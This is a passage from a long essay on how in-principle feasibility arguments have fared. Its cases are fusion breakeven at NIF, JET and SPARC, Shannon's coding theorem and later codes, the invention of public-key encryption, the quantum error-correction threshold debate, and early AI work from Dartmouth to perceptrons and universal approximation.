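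Researchers soon raised their estimate of breakeven to 100 kilojoules or more, close to their 1962 estimate, after finding that instabilities and very fast electrons limited how intense the light could usefully be. The new estimate was still about twenty times too low.

### The ignition campaign

By the time Livermore finished the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in 2009, its simulations were far better than those of 1972. The laser has 192 beams and was meant to deliver 1.8 megajoules. *Cloud and Microjet Mix* (McCall, 2022) describes eight versions of the campaign's main target. Simulations showed plenty of margin, predicting more than 5 megajoules of fusion energy from seven of them and 1.4 from the weakest.

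Outside experts were more cautious, and GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* reported in April 2010 that they thought ignition was unlikely on the first attempt, planned for late that year. Livermore had taken four years to act on a recommendation to set up a standing committee of outside reviewers.

The campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition, and its best shots had released only a few kilojoules. Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, summarised the views of ten outside reviewers that July. They praised the laser and the measurements, and blamed the predictions:

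- The X-rays drove the capsule less strongly than expected, and modellers had needed to adjust the drive in their simulations by up to 60% to match the experiments.
- Above about 300 km/s, material from the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it. The design needed 370 km/s.
- The implosions were lopsided, and the pressure at the centre reached only a third to a half of what ignition required.

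In *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (Physics Today, 2012), an official said that if the simulation codes had been accurate, he would have been announcing ignition. The planners had relied on the same codes to choose their route to ignition, so the error made them miss their schedule as well as get the forecast wrong.

A National Academies panel correctly judged ignition by this method unlikely within several years, but some sceptics then became too pessimistic. By May 2016, the American Institute of Physics reported, government reviewers were questioning whether NIF could ignite at all in its existing configuration. In August 2022 McCall argued that shock waves would always knock particles off the inside of the diamond shell and into the fuel, so the laser pulses then in use were unlikely to ignite a target. He had good reason to distrust the simulations,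 because his own one-dimensional calculation gave 13.9 megajoules for a shot that had produced 1.3.

On 5 December 2022, a little over three months after McCall's paper, NIF fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy into a target that released 3.15 megajoules. The designers had kept the shocks and the diamond shell, but made the shell thicker and used slightly more laser energy. McCall had shown that mixing was a serious problem but underestimated how much of it a better capsule could tolerate.

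### Results so far

Energy gain here means fusion energy divided by the energy delivered to the plasma or target, and a value above 1 is scientific breakeven.

| Machine | Method | Date | Energy gain (*Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR, United States | Tokamak | 1990s | 0.27 |
| JET, Britain | Tokamak | 1997 | 0.64 |
| JET | Tokamak | 2021 | 0.33 |
| JET | Tokamak | 2023 | 0.37 |
| NIF, United States | Laser | August 2021 | about 0.7 |
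| NIF | Laser | December 2022 | 1.5 |
| NIF | Laser | April 2025 | 4.13 |

Wurzel and Hsu explain that JET's later figures were lower because its operators were testing long pulses for a bigger machine, not trying for a record gain. The operators did set records for the total energy from one pulse, 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023. JET then shut down, and no tokamak has yet reached breakeven.

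NIF's record shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes the shot as a retest of a design that had previously produced 5 megajoules, and credits the increase to a better target and better laser delivery. This 70% increase from the same design suggests that small imperfections still matter a great deal. The laboratory was still citing 8.6 megajoules as its record in March 2026. In February, Brunton (2026) reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy.

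JET's experiments helped prepare for ITER, a larger machine that 33 countries are building in southern France. Its designers aim for a gain of 10. When the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in about ten years. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting research in 2034 and using deuterium–tritium fuel in 2039.

### The case for SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT in 2018, hopes to reach net fusion energy before ITER with a much smaller tokamak called SPARC. Its magnets use newer superconductors that tolerate much stronger fields. The pressure a magnetic field can hold grows as *B*², and at a given temperature fusion power grows with the square of the pressure, so the power per cubic metre grows as *B*⁴. SPARC's field of 12.2 tesla, against 5.3 for ITER, should allow about 28 times the power from the same volume.

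*Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported in August that the company was completing SPARC's assembly and predicted a gain above 10. Later that month, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) gave the company's reasons for expecting to pass breakeven. Shankland works for the company, which had just raised a billion dollars, so the article is advocacy, but it is still a good example of a present-day feasibility argument because outsiders can check its reasons.

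According to the case for SPARC, a machine designed for a gain of 10 can fall well short and still exceed 1. NIF's designers had a margin too, and missed by a factor of about a thousand. But their margin came from simulations of implosions nobody had yet produced, while SPARC's comes largely from confinement times measured in working tokamaks, one of which had already reached a gain of 0.64. SPARC's strong magnetic field is also a fairly short extrapolation, since MIT's Alcator C-Mod had run at up to 8 tesla. SPARC's physicists calculated in 2020 that the gain would be about 11 if the plasma held its heat as well as the measurements suggest, and would still exceed 2 if it held its heat only 70% as long, though that shortfall would use up most of the margin.

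The magnets were the least certain part, and the company tested them first. It ran a large prototype in 2021 and another, for the pulsed magnets, in 2024. By August 2026 it had tested thirteen of the main production magnets and found them almost identical. Langley and the British landship designers would have avoided some of their problems if they had also tested the least certain parts first.

Shankland also describes two routes to breakeven. The operators could run the magnets at full strength and leave the plasma in its ordinary state, L-mode, or run them at a lower field and push the plasma into H-mode. Having both options helps because each avoids the other's most doubtful premise. L-mode does not require reaching the heating threshold for H-mode, which physicists struggled for decades to predict, and H-mode does not need the magnets' full field. Both routes still require the assembled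 machine to work as a whole, the confinement measurements to hold in a new range, and the operators to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and dumps its energy into the walls. The article gives no probability for any of these requirements.

The company's confidence about breakeven seems reasonable, but its dates have been less reliable. In 2021 it planned to demonstrate net energy by 2025, but in late August 2026 it still expected to start SPARC "in coming months".

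### From breakeven to a power station

Scientific breakeven counts only the energy that reaches the plasma or target. A power station also has to run its own lasers, heaters and magnets, and it loses energy whenever it turns electricity into heating or heat into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu express this as an engineering gain, the electricity a plant sells divided by the electricity it consumes:

*Q*eng = η₁η₂(*Q* + 1) − 1

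η₁ is the share of electricity that becomes heating at the plasma or target, and η₂ is the share of the plant's heat that becomes electricity. The plant only powers itself when *Q*eng is zero. With η₂ at 40%:

| Method | η₁ | *Q* at which the plant just powers itself |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, efficient heating | 50% | 4 |
| Laser, efficient | 10% | 24 |
| Laser, NIF's efficiency | 0.7% | about 360 |

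NIF draws about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so even its record shot returned less than 3% of that as fusion energy. Its builders wanted it mainly for weapons research and did not try to make it efficient. A power plant also needs electricity left over to sell, and Wurzel and Hsu think practical power will probably require a gain of at least 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers.

The claim that fusion will be useful depends on more than energy gain. Tritium has a half-life of twelve years and is very rare in nature, so a plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which nobody has done at full scale. Neutrons from the fusion reactions gradually damage the structure around the plasma. A laser plant would have to fire about ten times a second, while NIF fires roughly once a day. Wurzel and Hsu observe that most private companies have chosen methods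 with worse results so far because they expect those methods to lead to cheaper or simpler plants.

The claims made for fusion score very differently:

| Claim | Kind | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, dense fuel held long enough releases more energy than it receives | Physics | Right |
| Some laser machine can reach breakeven | Class | Right since December 2022 |
| Some magnetic machine can reach breakeven | Class | Open, best result 0.64 |
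| Less than a kilojoule of laser light may be enough | Design | Too low by about 2,000 times so far |
| The 2010–2012 targets will ignite | Design | Wrong |
| SPARC will pass breakeven | Design | Untested |
| A fusion plant will sell power at a bearable cost | Use | Open |

Forecasts of when fusion power would be achieved have been the least accurate. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reports that the planners of a later laser power station at Livermore hoped for commercial power in the 2020s.

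Commonwealth Fusion promises a 400-megawatt plant called ARC, in Virginia, for the early 2030s. In June the company announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). That is more scrutiny than most proposals get, but ARC is still what Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, would have called a paper reactor. SPARC can test how well the plasma behaves, but it will not breed tritium or generate electricity. ARC would have to do both for the first time while also earning money.

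## Proofs that a solution exists: error-correcting codes, encryption and quantum computers

Lawson's fusion criteria were correct, but meeting them depended on a confinement time that nobody could calculate. A mathematical theorem is the strongest kind of in-principle argument, because its conclusion must be true whenever its assumptions are. It may still be of little use to an engineer. A non-constructive proof shows that something exists without giving a way to find it. For example, at least two people in any group of 367 must share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible birthdays, but this proof doesn't show which people they are. A constructive proof provides a method, although carrying it out may take longer than the universe has existed.

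Engineers took 45 years to get close to the limit in Claude Shannon's 1948 coding theorem. British cryptographers took less than four years to make James Ellis's encryption theorem practical. Builders of quantum computers are still trying to meet the conditions of a theorem from 1996.

### Shannon's coding theorem

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, asked how fast anyone can send information through a channel that garbles some of it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he imagined a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred at random. It is tempting to say that 990 digits a second get through, but the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. If the channel flipped half of them, 500 would still arrive correct by luck, and the receiver would learn nothing. Shannon therefore subtracted the information needed to locate the errors.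 If the channel flips each digit with probability *p*, its capacity, as a share of the raw speed, is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01 this is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919, or 919 bits a second.

The obvious protection against errors is repetition. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%, but it also cuts the speed from 1,000 bits a second to 333. Sending five copies cuts the error rate to about 0.001% and the speed to 200. Shannon proved that at any speed below 919 bits a second, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes, and that no code can do so at any higher speed. This is surprising because one would expect the speed to fall to zero as the errors do, as it does with repetition.

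His proof works as follows for a speed of 900 bits a second:

1. The sender collects the data into long blocks of *T* seconds. There are 2^(900*T*) possible messages, and 2^(1000*T*) strings of digits that could represent them.
2. The sender picks a string for each message at random. These strings are the codewords.
3. The channel flips about 1% of the digits, so any received string could have come from about 2^(81*T*) sent ones.
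4. The receiver looks for a codeword among those candidates. The right one is almost certainly there. The expected number of wrong ones is 2^(900*T*) × 2^(81*T*) ÷ 2^(1000*T*) = 2^(−19*T*), which approaches zero as the blocks get longer.
5. That figure is an average over all possible codes, and at least one code must be as good as the average.

Shannon pointed out that the argument proves more than this, since almost all the codes are close to ideal. Anyone could therefore find a good code by tossing coins. The code would be hard to use, though, because the receiver has to search the whole codebook, which for ten-second blocks has 2^9000 entries, a number with 2,710 digits. Shannon called following his method "generally impractical". He had proved a class claim about as thoroughly as anyone can, but he had no design that could be built.

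### The search for a usable decoder

Useful codes existed from the start. Shannon's paper mentions one by his colleague Richard Hamming that corrects any single error in a block of seven digits. But Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, explain that for the next couple of decades most researchers used an algebraic approach that did not lead to Shannon's limit. They made codewords differ in as many places as possible, which guarantees that the decoder can correct a certain number of errors. Approaching the limit requires a code that looks random and corrects nearly all the *likely* errors. Many decoders also began by rounding each received signal to 0 or 1. This discarded the information about how doubtful the signal was, so the sender needed 1.6 to 2 times as much power.

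In the early 1960s, Robert Gallager, a doctoral student at MIT, found a method that would eventually work. His codes consist of many small checks, each requiring a handful of digits to contain an even number of ones. The decoder starts with a probability for every digit, uses each check to revise the probabilities of its digits, and repeats this until every check is satisfied. It never searches the codebook and can miss the best answer, but the work in each round grows only in proportion to the length of the block.

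Researchers largely forgot Gallager's codes for more than thirty years. Costello and Forney find the neglect understandable in the 1960s and 1970s, when the codes were much too complex for the available electronics, but harder to explain after that. Michael Tanner pointed out in 1981 that decoders of this type would suit parallel chips, but researchers forgot his paper too.

The breakthrough came from outside the main line of research. Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design, was studying how to put an existing decoder on a chip when he wondered whether repeated decoding could improve the result. In 1993 he, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes. Two simple encoders process the same data, one in its original order and the other after shuffling it. Two decoders then take turns, each passing the other only the information it has added. Many specialists assumed that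 the inventors were wrong by a factor of two, but other laboratories confirmed the results within a year. David MacKay and Daniel Spielman then independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's.

Engineers measure progress by how much more signal power a code needs than Shannon's minimum. The table gives approximate figures for a channel with steady random noise, at an error rate of about one in 100,000 (one in a million for the last row).

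| Method | Power needed, relative to Shannon's minimum |
|---|---|
| No code | 6 times |
| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 1.17 times |
| Improved Gallager-type code, 2001 (simulated) | 1.01 times |

In theory, the gap had arguably closed much earlier. In 1966 David Forney proved that codes built in two layers could work at any speed up to the limit, with decoding effort that grows only as a power of the block length. NASA's code used his idea but still needed nearly twice the minimum power, because decoding effort that grows this slowly can still be enormous to begin with.

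In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, with an explicit construction, a fast decoder and a proof that they reach capacity on channels like Shannon's example. His method combines many uses of a channel so that nearly all of them act like either almost perfect or almost useless channels. In Shannon's example, about 92% become almost perfect, and the sender puts the data in those. The 5G mobile standard uses polar codes for control signals and Gallager's codes for data.

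The practical gap closed when researchers replaced exact decoding with an approximation that took little computation, and chips became fast enough to run it. Slow electronics can explain the first twenty years of the delay, but much of the rest looks like neglect, because Gallager had already published the main idea.

### Encryption without a shared secret

In the 1960s, armed forces struggled to distribute the vast numbers of secret keys their codes required. Everyone assumed that the sender and recipient had to share a secret, because otherwise an eavesdropper would be in the same position as the recipient. James Ellis, a cryptographer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a 1944 report changed his mind. Its unknown author had proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper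 would hear only noise, and the callers needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in the encryption.

Ellis then asked whether ordinary written messages could work this way. The proof came to him in bed one night and took a few minutes. It uses three enormous look-up tables, which can all be public:

1. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in a *key table*, and openly sends the result, *x*.
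2. The sender looks up *x* and the message *m* together in a *locking table*, and sends back the result, *z*.
3. The recipient looks up *z* and *k* in an *unlocking table*, whose entries are arranged so that the answer is always *m*.

An eavesdropper sees *x* and *z* but needs *k*. If the tables are large and random enough, working backwards from *x* to *k* is hopeless. Building the tables is also hopeless, because with hundred-digit numbers even the key table would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Ellis published his theorem inside the agency in January 1970.

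Ellis's colleagues easily found calculations that behaved like the key table and the locking table, but none that behaved like the unlocking table. Ellis worried that they might be "trying to break some subtle law of mathematics". He was weak at number theory, so he left the search to others.

Clifford Cocks solved the problem in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers as *k* and multiplies them to get *x*. The sender raises the message to the power *x*, divides by *x*, and sends the remainder. With the primes 3 and 11, *x* is 33. To send the number 5, the sender divides 5³³ by 33 and sends the remainder, 26. The recipient uses the two primes to calculate that the original message leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11 and 2 when divided by 3. The only such number below 33 is 5. An eavesdropper would have to find the factors of 33, which is easy, but factoring the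 product of two very large primes is far harder, though nobody has proved that it must be hard. Ellis noted that the method follows his theorem exactly, with a multiplication in place of the key table.

Malcolm Williamson, another colleague, found a different method within a couple of months, and later a simpler one. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published a scheme nearly the same as Williamson's simpler one. The RSA algorithm, which includes Cocks's method as a special case, followed in 1977. GCHQ did not disclose until 1997 that its researchers had been first, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

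### Why encryption was quicker

Ellis's proof divided the problem into three functions, and his colleagues soon had two of them, so they knew exactly what was missing. Cocks found it using mathematics that was about two centuries old. Shannon's proof gave no such description of a practical decoder. Gallager had to invent a new kind of algorithm, and the chips to run it came later.

The two problems also had different standards of success. Any secure and practical scheme would have satisfied Ellis, whereas Shannon had set an exact limit and engineers kept working until they were within a few per cent of it. Coding also succeeded quickly by Ellis's looser standard, since Hamming's code appeared in Shannon's paper and NASA launched a mission that used an error-correcting code in 1968.

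The public history of encryption supports this explanation. Diffie and Hellman suggested in April 1976 that encryption without a shared secret might be possible, and the RSA algorithm appeared a year later. Both groups may also have benefited from having several possible routes to a practical scheme. Ellis noted that such a scheme did not have to follow his theorem, and Williamson's scheme did not follow it.

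### The quantum threshold theorem

A large enough quantum computer could factor Cocks's numbers quickly, using an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, but slight disturbances ruin these states. Shor and others showed in the mid-1990s that a code can protect them by spreading one *logical* qubit over several *physical* ones, without copying it, and detecting errors without reading the data. Some physicists had argued that such protection was impossible, because quantum states vary continuously and physics forbids copying an unknown one.

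The correcting operations are themselves faulty, however, so correction might add more errors than it removes. Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, proved that it doesn't have to if the error rate per operation is below a fixed threshold. Their method is to encode the computation, then encode the encoded version, and so on. In a simple case, the code corrects any single fault, so an encoded operation fails only if two faults coincide. If *p* is the physical error rate and *p*ₜ the threshold, the error rate after *r* levels is about

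*p*ᵣ = *p*ₜ (*p*/*p*ₜ)^(2^*r*)

Four levels of error correction reduce an error rate of half the threshold to 1/65,536 of the threshold, but an error rate of twice the threshold rises with every level. The number of extra qubits and operations grows only slowly with the size of the computation.

Aharonov and Ben-Or's guarantee applies if faults strike different qubits and moments independently, or at least if any correlation between faults fades exponentially with distance and time. They thought real machines were likely to meet this condition. The error rate also had to be at most about one in a million, though that limit applied only to their own scheme. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) reports a threshold between 0.5% and 1.1% for a newer code in simulations, at least 5,000 times as high.

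### What the sceptics expect of real noise

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes any real machine. In *Revisiting the hopes for scalable quantum computation* (2012), he objected that the proof treats its assumptions as exact. The assumptions he listed include independent noise, no systematic errors and no unwanted interactions between qubits, and he complained that hardly anyone had worked out how closely each had to hold. He overstated this, because Aharonov and Ben-Or's proof already covers systematic inaccuracies and some correlated noise. But Daniel Gottesman, who helped develop the theory, conceded part of the point in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, where he wrote that he knew of no implementation that satisfied all the usual assumptions.

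The mathematician Gil Kalai has a more specific objection. Error correction requires entanglement, in which several qubits share a state that cannot be described one qubit at a time. In 2006 he conjectured that whenever two qubits are entangled, noise sometimes scrambles both at once, about as often as it would during a direct operation between them. Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, gives an example in which two qubits become entangled through a third, using two operations that each fail with probability 0.005. On the standard assumptions, noise scrambles both outer qubits together only if both operations fail, and the probability of that is 0.000025. Kalai expects the probability to be close to 0.005, which is 200 times as high.

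Paired errors of this kind would imply much larger ones. In a simple model, Kalai proves that if noise affects every pair of qubits this way, at least a quarter of all the qubits in a large machine go wrong together about once in 900 rounds, and adding qubits would not help.

Kalai acknowledges that he worked backwards, looking for a kind of noise that would defeat error correction, and that he did not think the conjecture alone should change anyone's mind. The conjecture is still open after twenty years, although experimenters could begin to test it with three or four qubits.

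### Below the threshold

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, August 2024) reported the first clear demonstration that a larger surface code has a lower error rate. The surface code arranges qubits in a grid, and a code of distance *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 of them. Each time the researchers raised the distance by two, from 3 to 5 to 7, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits, four more than the formula gives, and failed in 0.143% of correction cycles. It kept its information 2.4 times as long as its best single qubit did. A Chinese team has since reported a surface code below the threshold too.

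Many useful computations need error rates below one in ten billion. If the factor of 2.14 held, one logical qubit of that quality would need a distance of about 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits. Sceptics dispute whether it would hold. The philosopher of science Amit Hagar, who says he has no stake in the outcome, objects in *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) that extrapolating from distance 7 to distance 30 assumes the noise model in dispute.

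Google's results contain evidence for both sides. The researchers attributed about 17% of the error budget to correlated errors and expected these to matter more as other errors shrank. They also ran a simpler code, which guards against only one type of error, up to distance 29. Bursts of unknown cause hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, roughly every hour, and kept the code's error rate from falling below about one in ten billion. Earlier chips had bursts every ten seconds, but engineers largely eliminated those by redesigning a component. That supports the view that correlated noise is an engineering problem, though engineers may keep finding new sources of it.

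These results don't settle Kalai's conjecture. The simpler code involves little entanglement, so it barely tests it. The largest surface code failed about once in 700 cycles, which is too often to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 900. If the improvement continued, a distance-11 code would fail about once in 3,200 cycles and would be a much better test.

By late 2026 several companies were computing with logical qubits, but their numbers are hard to compare. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a machine with 70 error-corrected logical qubits did in that time what would take ordinary supercomputers years. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but its code can only detect errors, not correct them (Ivezic, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, 2026). Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 12 logical qubits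 and 97 physical ones. They said that parts of the computation were fault-tolerant but that they had not established this for the whole (Quantum.world, *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*, 2026). Quantinuum's Helios processor also reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%. Hughes takes this as a sign that useful machines may need far fewer qubits than expected (*A new record in quantum error correction*, 2026).

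The claim that error correction can make a quantum memory better than its parts is therefore true, but whether it can do so at every scale remains open.

### What to ask of a theorem

Relying on a theorem requires knowing how closely its assumptions match real conditions. Shannon's assumptions match deep space unusually well, because the only noise there is steady random noise in the receiver. Costello and Forney give this as one reason why engineers first used the most powerful codes on space missions.

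Proofs of impossibility need the same check. The rule against copying quantum states is correct, but quantum error correction turned out not to need copies. Gwern Branwen's *Technology Forecasting* gives another example, the argument that AI can never be dangerous because many important problems are hopelessly slow to solve in the worst case. The mathematics may be right, but a dangerous system would not have to solve the worst cases, and an approximate answer is often good enough.

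A proof may also assume an unlimited supply of a scarce resource. Shannon's proof set no limit on the receiver's computing time, and Ellis's set none on the size of the tables. Hagar argues that the original threshold theorem left out calibration, fast decoding, cooling and control power. Google's engineers recalibrated their processor three times in a 15-hour test, although its performance held steady throughout. Hagar cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that breaking one RSA key would take about 125 megawatts, a quarter of the output of a typical coal-fired power station. That figure corresponds to 20 million qubits, so codes that need fewer qubits could reduce it a great deal. Hagar proposes measuring how many extra watts a machine needs for each tenfold cut in errors.

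It also matters whether the proof is constructive, and how much computation the construction would take. Shannon's proof gave a recipe for good codes, but nobody could decode them. Forney's proof included a decoder that was efficient only in theory. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some neural network can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired, but it gives no practical way to train that network. Theorems about AI debate have a similar limitation.

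## Early artificial intelligence: a general claim and the wrong methods

Claude Shannon, who proved the coding theorem, also put his name to a much less rigorous in-principle argument. In August 1955, he and three colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College studying what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Machines can now do much of what the four had in mind, but mainly through a method that most researchers had given up by the early 1970s.

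### The conjecture and the first bets

The conjecture is a general claim because it doesn't specify a design. McCarthy and colleagues supported it by arguing that if any machine can do a job, a programmer can make a digital computer simulate that machine. This is true, but they assumed that thinking is a job a machine can do.

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" also listed several approaches, including manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and arranging networks of simulated nerve cells so that they formed concepts. According to the proposal, the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, "not lack of machine capacity," and a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one problem in a summer.

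Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, bet on rules. They thought a program could reason by manipulating symbols, such as the letters in a logical formula. With their colleague J. C. Shaw they wrote the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs, and then the General Problem Solver (GPS), which was meant to work on any subject. GPS repeated three steps:

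1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an operation that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the rules don't yet allow that operation, make reaching a situation where they do into a new goal, and return to step 1.

In a 1957 speech written with Newell, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He added that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020).

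The evidence for these predictions was thin. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic, but the logician Hao Wang's program proved all 52 in under five minutes without any of the rules of thumb that Newell and Simon considered essential. A geometry program had won praise for a proof that was thought to be new but was about 1,600 years old. The General Problem Solver (GPS) could solve puzzles about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Newell and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960.

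These programs showed that a machine could search for solutions when a person had already specified the problem, the permitted operations and the goal. Simon had extrapolated from this to problems that nobody knew how to specify. Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the difficulties in organising such programs were still unsolved. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he spent much of his later career trying to overcome the programs' "limitations and inflexibilities".

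### What a perceptron is certain to learn

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, pursued neural networks. His perceptron, published in 1958, multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns from labelled examples. When it wrongly outputs 0, the learning rule adds each input to its weight, and when it wrongly outputs 1, the rule subtracts each input from its weight.

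The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that this works if some set of weights classifies every example correctly. Such examples are called *linearly separable*, which for two inputs means that a straight line can divide the 1s from the 0s. To simplify the proof, the threshold can count as one more weight. Suppose a set of weights *u*, scaled to length 1, classifies every example correctly by a margin of at least γ, and no example is longer than *R*. The learner starts with all its weights *w* at zero.

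1. Each correction moves *w* towards *u*, raising *w*·*u* by at least γ. After *k* corrections, *w*·*u* is at least *k*γ.
2. Corrections happen only on mistakes, when *w* points the wrong way for that example, so each adds at most *R*² to the squared length of *w*. After *k* corrections the length is at most *R*√*k*.
3. Since *w*·*u* cannot exceed the length of *w*, *k*γ ≤ *R*√*k*, and therefore *k* ≤ (*R*/γ)².

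With a margin of a tenth of *R*, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it processes. This was a remarkable result for a learning machine, but it requires that some weights *u* separate the examples. If none do, the corrections never stop.

The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single perceptron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t* would have to satisfy four conditions:

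- inputs 0, 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*
- inputs 1, 0 give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*
- inputs 0, 1 give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*
- inputs 1, 1 give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

Adding the middle two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so training cannot find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

A second layer solves the problem. Let one hidden unit, *h*₁, output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, and another, *h*₂, output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5. The output unit gives them weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5:

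| *x*₁, *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *The Perceptron Controversy*, Yuxi Liu recalls working out a multilayer network for XOR within minutes of first hearing about the problem. Liu also saw that a single perceptron can compute NAND (the opposite of "and"), and that engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. Networks with several layers could therefore *represent* XOR and much else. But researchers lacked an efficient way to find the weights from examples, because Rosenblatt's rule provided no way to correct a hidden unit.

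### What Minsky and Papert proved

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) covers much more than XOR. Minsky and Papert studied machines in which a layer of fixed detectors examines parts of an image and a single unit weighs their outputs. They proved that such a machine can compute parity (whether the number of black dots is odd) only if at least one detector examines the whole image.

To prove this result, suppose every detector ignores at least one dot. For any detector, pair up the images that differ only in a dot it ignores. Each pair contains one odd and one even image, and the detector responds identically to both, so its total response to all odd images equals its total response to all even ones. The same is true of any weighted sum of detectors, but a machine that recognised parity would need a higher sum for every odd image than for any even one.

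They also showed that to tell whether a figure is in one piece, at least one detector must take input from a number of dots that grows at least as fast as the square root of the image's size. A vote among local detectors therefore cannot answer some questions about the whole image. These theorems are correct.

Many readers took Minsky and Papert's theorems to cover neural networks in general. The textbook chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* contrasts the proof that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR with the common belief that *no* neural network can. Minsky and Papert encouraged this belief by adding an "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to more layers would be "sterile", though they left the question for further research. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, since they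 had labelled it as a guess, but readers gave it the same authority as the theorems.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the view of the book as a refutation spread because it suited researchers in symbolic AI, who were establishing their own field and its funding. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers also rewrote the history.

### Universal approximation

In 1989 several mathematicians independently proved theorems that seemed to settle the matter the other way. They considered a network with one hidden layer of *N* units and an output

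*F*(*x*) = *v*₁σ(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *v*_*N* σ(*w*_*N*·*x* + *b*_*N*)

Here σ is a smooth version of the perceptron's threshold that rises from 0 to 1. For any continuous function on a bounded region that includes its edges, and any error tolerance, there are an *N* and a set of weights for which *F* stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region.

With one input and a steep σ, each unit is nearly a step. Subtracting one step from another that starts slightly earlier leaves a narrow block, as *h*₁ − *h*₂ does in the XOR network. Blocks of the right heights, placed side by side, can follow any continuous curve.

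This existence proof has the usual gaps. It doesn't guarantee that the network will be small enough to build. Dividing each input's range into ten intervals takes ten blocks for one input, a hundred for two and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a small grey image of 28 by 28 dots. Real tasks usually need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't show which tasks do or how many units they need. It also assumes that the function is known, whereas someone building a translation program has only examples of translations, and countless functions fit any finite set of examples but would translate the next sentence differently. The theorem provides no way to find the weights either. A big enough look-up table can also approximate any continuous function, so the theorem gave little reason to expect that neural networks would learn to translate.

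### The box in the pen

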